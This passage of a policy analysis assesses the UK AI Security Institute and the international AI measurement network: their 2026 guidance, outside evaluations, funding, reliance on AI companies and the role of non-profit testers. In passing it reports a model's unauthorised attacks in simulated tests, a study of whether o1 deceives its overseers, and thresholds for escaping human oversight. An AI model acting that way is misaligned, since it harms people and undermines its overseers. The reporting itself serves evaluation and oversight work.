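The press was more direct about the removal of the word "safety". MLex reported it in the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) called the change a rebrand but otherwise kept close to the government's explanation.

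Another reason for the change, which neither Beaumont nor the government mentioned, was that two of the Network's most important members, the British and American institutes, had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. A neutral name may also have made it easier for the US to stay. If that was a purpose of the change, it seems to have worked, since the American side was publishing the Network's conclusions again two months later.

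The new name is arguably more accurate, because participants in all three exercises said they were mainly interested in methods, not in how safe the models were. But the 2024 mission statement said the purpose of measuring was to understand the risks of AI and "minimize harm". A measurement network can consider itself successful if its measurements are accurate, even if nobody acts on them.

### What the Network did in 2026

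In February 2026, shortly before an international AI summit in India, the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. UK AISI's version is *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and the American version is NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The members of the Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July and completed their first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside organisations that test AI models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep records that help find errors. Several of these topics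 correspond to problems from the first exercise, such as the different limits on how much a model could write.

Three members also published their own papers. The French institute argued that testers with little time or money should first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI products, not just the models inside them. Canada's institute argued that testers should publish as much as they can and hold back only dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons. The Network's own exercises fall short of that standard. It did not name the models in its fraud tests, and it is hard to see what danger there was in naming them.

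Until 2026 the exercises mostly gave the institutes practice in working together rather than shared methods. The participants still learned from one exercise to the next. After the three teams' maths scores differed in the first exercise, they agreed on the instructions for the hacking tests before starting the second. In the third they used two AI judges and hid the judges' verdicts from the human graders.

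The institutes did not act on some other lessons from earlier exercises. After the second exercise, Vij and colleagues recommended running every test several times, because a model may answer the same question differently on another day. In the third exercise, the institutes again ran the fraud and privacy tests only once. They also kept using two software platforms, Moonshot for the multilingual tests and Inspect for the hacking tests.

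The July 2026 guidance is a shared method, but a limited one. It is not binding, builds largely on an existing American document, and covers automated tests of language models. The members planned to turn to agents next, a year after publishing their exercise on agents. The Network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise by July 2026. The two detailed reports published in January 2026 under its new name describe tests from 2025.

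*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the second exercise as evidence that safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It calls the testing "recent", although the first results were already 17 months old. The citation is evidence that people in the industry read the report on the exercise, but not that any company has improved its safeguards because of it.

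Progress on inclusion is mixed. Kenya's team wrote ten new fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili, a language that many developers would probably have skipped. But in July 2026 the Network had the same ten members as in November 2024. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, was not one of them.

Membership in the network also did not protect the UK's access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. The network's mission statement did not rule out one member's government restricting another member's work in this way.

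### The UK's claims of international influence

Ilott and Leung described three larger achievements: commitments from companies, agreement between governments on which AI abilities were too dangerous, and an international scientific report.

The UK institute wrote that it had "secured" commitments from 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to identify, assess and manage the risks of their AI. South Korea co-hosted the summit with the UK, so it shares the credit. By 2026 there was some evidence that companies were keeping their commitments. OpenAI, for example, had defined levels of dangerous ability and announced that its Astra models had reached the highest level for hacking, though it may have done this for reasons unrelated to the commitments. The UK institute does not seem to have published a list of which companies have kept which commitments. The commitments did at least give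 critics a specific promise to cite in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

There has been less progress on common limits. In Seoul, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities without suitable protections, notably the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons or to escape human oversight. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung called such limits "tomorrow's red lines" and said the institute was working with others on specific thresholds.

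Two years later, governments do not seem to have agreed on any thresholds. Companies set their own, and the US has one for hacking that the director of the NSA helps set in a classified process. The Network has worked on how to measure a model's abilities but has not set a level at which anyone must act. Meanwhile, the models have kept improving. In 2026, the UK institute's tests found models that could break into a network that experts had tried to secure. With an agreed threshold, governments would have known in advance what to do with that result.

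The scientific report is the clearest success. The Bletchley summit commissioned it, Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK institute organises the work as its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 with contributions from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The first full edition followed in 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second involved over 100 experts, according to Kyodo News PR Wire, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

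The UK institute (AISI) deserves credit for keeping such a large project going, but not for the report's scientific content. AISI blurred this distinction in May 2024 by listing the interim report as one of its "products", next to its own software and tests.

There are signs that other countries use the report. South Korea's institute translated the 2025 edition and added examples from Korean law and technology, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). The UK could not have demanded this work, so it is better evidence of use than a launch event would be. The UK institute helped to organise an event on the 2026 edition at the British embassy in Seoul in May 2026, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

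The Korean translation also shows how hard it is to keep such a report current. It appeared in March 2026, more than a year after the original and a month after the second edition replaced it.

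## Has anyone outside checked whether the institutes made a difference?

Nobody seems to have published a formal independent evaluation of any government AI safety institute. MPs, journalists and policy researchers have informally assessed the UK institute, and most admire its expertise but worry that it has too little power. They relied heavily on what the institute, its department and the AI companies told them, and none seems to have estimated what would have happened without the institute.

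### Who has judged the UK institute

The best-informed outside verdict probably comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which called the institute's work "invaluable" in November 2026. Its members had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on 13 October about how they worked with the institute, and then questioned the institute itself. According to the committee's notice, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the session began with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The notice mentions no former employees of the institute, although they would be well placed to say which of its findings the companies had ignored.

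The committee was mainly judging the UK's laws, not the institute's performance. Most of the ten gaps it identified are missing powers or duties, and none is about whether the institute picks the right tests or runs them well. So "invaluable" deserves some weight as the opinion of MPs who had heard from several sides, but it isn't a measurement of the institute's work.

Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee's July request to question the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. He said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

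Two other parliamentary committees had been more critical in 2024. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the government had become "too focused on a narrow view of AI safety", according to the Society for Computers and Law. Shortly before that year's general election, the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee overstated what the companies had promised at Bletchley, but it compared what the institute was supposed to do with what it had done, which few later assessors have done.

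The most favourable assessment from outside Parliament came from Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an article they wrote in a personal capacity for the website Tech Policy Press. They called the institute "highly effective" because it had found dozens of vulnerabilities, persuaded non-profits to adopt its software, and brought skilled people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Their links for these achievements all lead to official sources, namely the department's annual report, the institute's own blog and the Civil Service Commission, which oversees government recruitment.

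Other assessments cover something broader than the institute or say little about its results. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), a report on the market for AI safety products, called the institute "world-leading" when it was eight months old. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), called the UK a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety, but thought its influence abroad was limited because it lacked America's direct hold over the industry and the EU's power over a large market. The White House's request a year later to withhold models from British testers supports their caution. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), published in The House, a magazine about Parliament, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

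Many of the people who know enough to judge the institute are also close to it. Ritchie and his co-authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri list among the organisations that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley summit. This doesn't make the judgement of Ritchie and his co-authors wrong, but a committee of MPs is further removed from the institute.

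### Are the tests too narrow?

Testing what a model can do gives little evidence of how safe it is in use. A model that can't hack anything could still summarise a patient's notes wrongly and cause an overdose, and safeguards might stop a model that hacks very well from ever doing so for a criminal. This objection applies to the institute's most striking results, the break-ins to simulated networks, because the institute had switched the safeguards off and nobody was defending the networks.

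The institute has a good answer to part of this. It tests safeguards as well as abilities, and measuring an ability without safeguards warns defenders before criminals get a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards. Harm in ordinary use is also hard to study before a model has ordinary users. The government plans for other regulators to deal with the hospital's problem at the point of use.

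But even with a perfect measurement, officials can't tell when to act unless there is an agreed limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of agreed definitions of acceptable harm and risk at the top of its list of gaps. For example, if a model completes 70% of expert hacking tasks, the institute can report that this is more than last year, but nobody has decided whether 70% is too much.

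The Lords committee made a related complaint that the debate on AI safety focused too much on catastrophe and neglected more immediate problems, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. This now looks weaker as a criticism of the institute's work on hacking, because the peers had asked for more attention to near-term security risks, and by 2026 hacking by AI was clearly one of them. The complaint still has some force for harms to society, especially since ministers told the institute not to focus on bias.

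### Does it depend too much on the companies?

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test a new model has a reason to keep that developer happy. The Lords committee saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, where a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. IBTimes UK quotes the committee's call for better governance in the department and regulators to guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink".

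Such influence could come through the institute's staff. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) mentions that they include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, all of which build models that the institute might test. People also move the other way. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA is separate from the institute, but the case shows how small the group of people working across government and AI companies is.

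The government is also starting to accept more help from the companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. But the government also wants its institute to report frankly on the two companies' models, and a dispute with either company now puts these credits at risk as well as early access.

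However, taxpayers fund the institute, and it doesn't sell its tests to the companies. TIME's report of January 2025 presented this as the institute's main attraction, describing researchers who could look for dangers "away from the conflicts of interest they'd face in the industry". The institute has also published results unwelcome to developers, such as GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. It also needs the expertise of the companies' former employees. Part of the criticism still holds, because nobody outside can tell whether the institute has softened or held back a finding to protect its access.

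### Could private companies do the work?

The Social Market Foundation forecast that the global market for AI assurance technology (tools that help users trust AI systems) would reach $276 billion by 2030. If so many firms will be paid to check AI systems, it is fair to ask why the government should pay for its own testers.

The forecast covers far more than tests of frontier models. It includes tools for security, auditing, authentication and risk management, and the foundation found that most of them still needed research investment before they could operate at scale. A firm that checks whether a bank's lending software follows the rules can't necessarily tell whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. If a private tester's customer is the developer, the tester also depends on that company for income as well as access.

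Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the institute and private firms as partners. They want the institute to set requirements for testing AI in sensitive infrastructure, and the UK's national accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them. This seems more realistic than replacing the institute, though the institute would need a wider remit. They also warn the institute against overstretching its staff, for example by funding research, which it already does through a £27 million alignment fund.

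### What the institute costs

The government has published several figures for what it planned to give the institute.

| Source or date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Launch of the original taskforce |
| Institute's website | £66 million a year | Annual funding |
| Spending Review 2025 | £240 million | Four years to March 2030 |
| October 2026 | £120 million extra | No period given |

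DSIT includes the £240 million in its research budget for the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, 9% less than the £66 million given on the AI Security Institute's website, even before inflation. If the extra £120 million covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. The extra money is presumably the institute's share of the £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office mentioned in November.

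These figures are budgets, and the published accounts don't seem to show the institute's spending separately. The figures also leave out some of its resources, such as its priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion and that other researchers also use.

We learn little by dividing the institute's funding by its stated results. At £66 million a year, the 13 months in which the institute tested at least 15 more models cost about £72 million, or up to £4.8 million per model, but that money also paid for research, grants, software and advice to ministers. Funding per technical employee is up to £660,000 a year, which also has to cover computing and all the other staff.

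A comparison with the US is a little more useful. TIME, in an extract carried by DiscountMags, put the UK institute's funding at about ten times that of its American counterpart. Yet both ran their own tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn, and the American reports were at least as detailed, so the UK institute was not ten times as productive at testing new models. But it did much more work of other kinds, and in 2026 it kept publishing results after the US centre had stopped.

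Nobody has shown that the institute has reduced losses from cyber-attacks, but it would need to reduce them only slightly to be worth its cost. DSIT's annual report estimates that cyber-attacks cost the UK economy nearly £15 billion a year, so a 0.44% reduction would save about £66 million, enough to cover a year's funding. This calculation ignores any benefit from preventing biological attacks or protecting people in other countries.

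The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, could check whether the institute made a difference, but so far it has only audited the accounts of the whole department. In the NAO's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2024-25*, its head gave a clean opinion, which means that the accounts are a fair record of the money but doesn't show whether the spending achieved anything. The NAO also does value-for-money studies, but the recent and planned work listed in its *Science and innovation*, such as studies of innovation in transport and the purchase of military drones, does not seem to include the institute.

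The department also did not mention losing access to AI companies' models in any of the ten main risks on its March 2026 register. Loss of access was the institute's biggest problem six months later.

### What non-profit testers can and can't do

Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, also tested OpenAI's o1, one of the models the British and American institutes tested jointly. METR looked at how well the model could carry out long tasks by itself, and Apollo at whether it would deceive the people overseeing it. The institutes concentrated on hacking, biology and software. The four organisations' tests overlapped only in part, but their work shows that a developer doesn't need a government to get outside testing before a release.

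The strongest reason for having a government body test models is still the one DSIT gave in 2023, that some tests depend on secret knowledge. A non-profit can hire a virologist but can't easily check a model's advice against what the state knows about biological weapons. The institute could also have the National Cyber Security Centre review its hardest simulated network, and the centre could warn organisations across the country about the results.

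A model may also fail a hacking test only because the testers stopped paying for more attempts. The AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests could understate the risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning is probably right, although it suits the institute, which is one of the best-funded testers in the world. The institute has also released optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the results are precise enough, which should help testers with less money.

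A government institute can also reach people a non-profit would struggle to reach. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the Prime Minister had committed to pushing for major safeguards after receiving the directors' letter. When the institute lost its early access to American models, a British minister lobbied for it.

That episode also shows the drawback of belonging to a government. The White House's request targeted British testers, so American non-profits may have kept their access while the institute was losing its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute faces growing competition from US non-profits and other public bodies. Non-profits can also criticise ministers freely and study bias. But they need a company's permission as much as the institute does, and a company can insist on cuts to what they write.

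### Evidence of a difference

The best evidence that the institute changed anything is still the developers' own accounts of what they fixed, especially Anthropic's decision to restructure its safeguards. The government claimed in its trends report factsheet that the institute's work gives the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development", but proof of commitment doesn't show that the work had an effect.

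Several of the other achievements that people credit to the institute might have happened anyway:

- **Institutes abroad.** Cavanaugh and Camilleri treat the spread of similar bodies partly as recognition of the UK's success. But TIME noted that the US founded its institute at the same time, so it can't have been copying a record that did not exist yet. The UK's influence on later institutes, such as Canada's, is more plausible.
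- **The assurance industry.** The same authors credit the organisations around the institute and the Bletchley summit with 12,500 jobs and over £1 billion a year for the economy. Ritchie and colleagues mention an official plan from 2021 for a private AI assurance industry, two years before the institute existed, so some of this growth was probably coming in any case.
- **Talent in government.** Hiring over 100 technical staff is a real achievement for a ministry. But if a researcher leaves a safety team at Anthropic for the institute, the world gains a safety researcher only if Anthropic fills the vacancy. The gain is larger when the recruit would otherwise have worked on something else.

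A much better way to measure the institute's effect on safeguards would be to have the institute and a developer's own team test the same model separately, then compare the flaws they find. If the institute found 12 flaws, the developer found 20, and 8 were on both lists, the developer would have missed 4 flaws (12 − 8) without the institute. Those 4 are the institute's direct contribution if nobody else would have found them before release.

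The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both teams missed. The developer found 8 of the institute's 12 flaws, or two-thirds. If the developer's 20 flaws are also two-thirds of all the flaws, there are 30. The two teams found 24 between them, so about 6 remain. This method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find, so in practice the number remaining would probably be higher. The companies and the institute must already have most of the records needed for such a comparison, but they have not published one.

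The interruption of September 2026 offers another chance to check, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Any serious flaw the institute finds in the model now is one that Anthropic and its other testers either missed before release or knew about and left in place. Finding several would be good evidence that the institute's tests normally add something, but if it finds none, the missing test may have mattered less than the headlines suggested. One model can't settle the question, but this comes closer to a fair comparison than anything published so far.

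Measuring whether the institute prevents actual harm is harder, because nobody has a complete count of the harm. In March 2026, an MP asked ministers how the institute received systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, according to Parallel Parliament. Eight months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting among what the UK lacked. Until companies have to report incidents, a fall in the number made public could mean either that AI has become safer or that companies are disclosing less.
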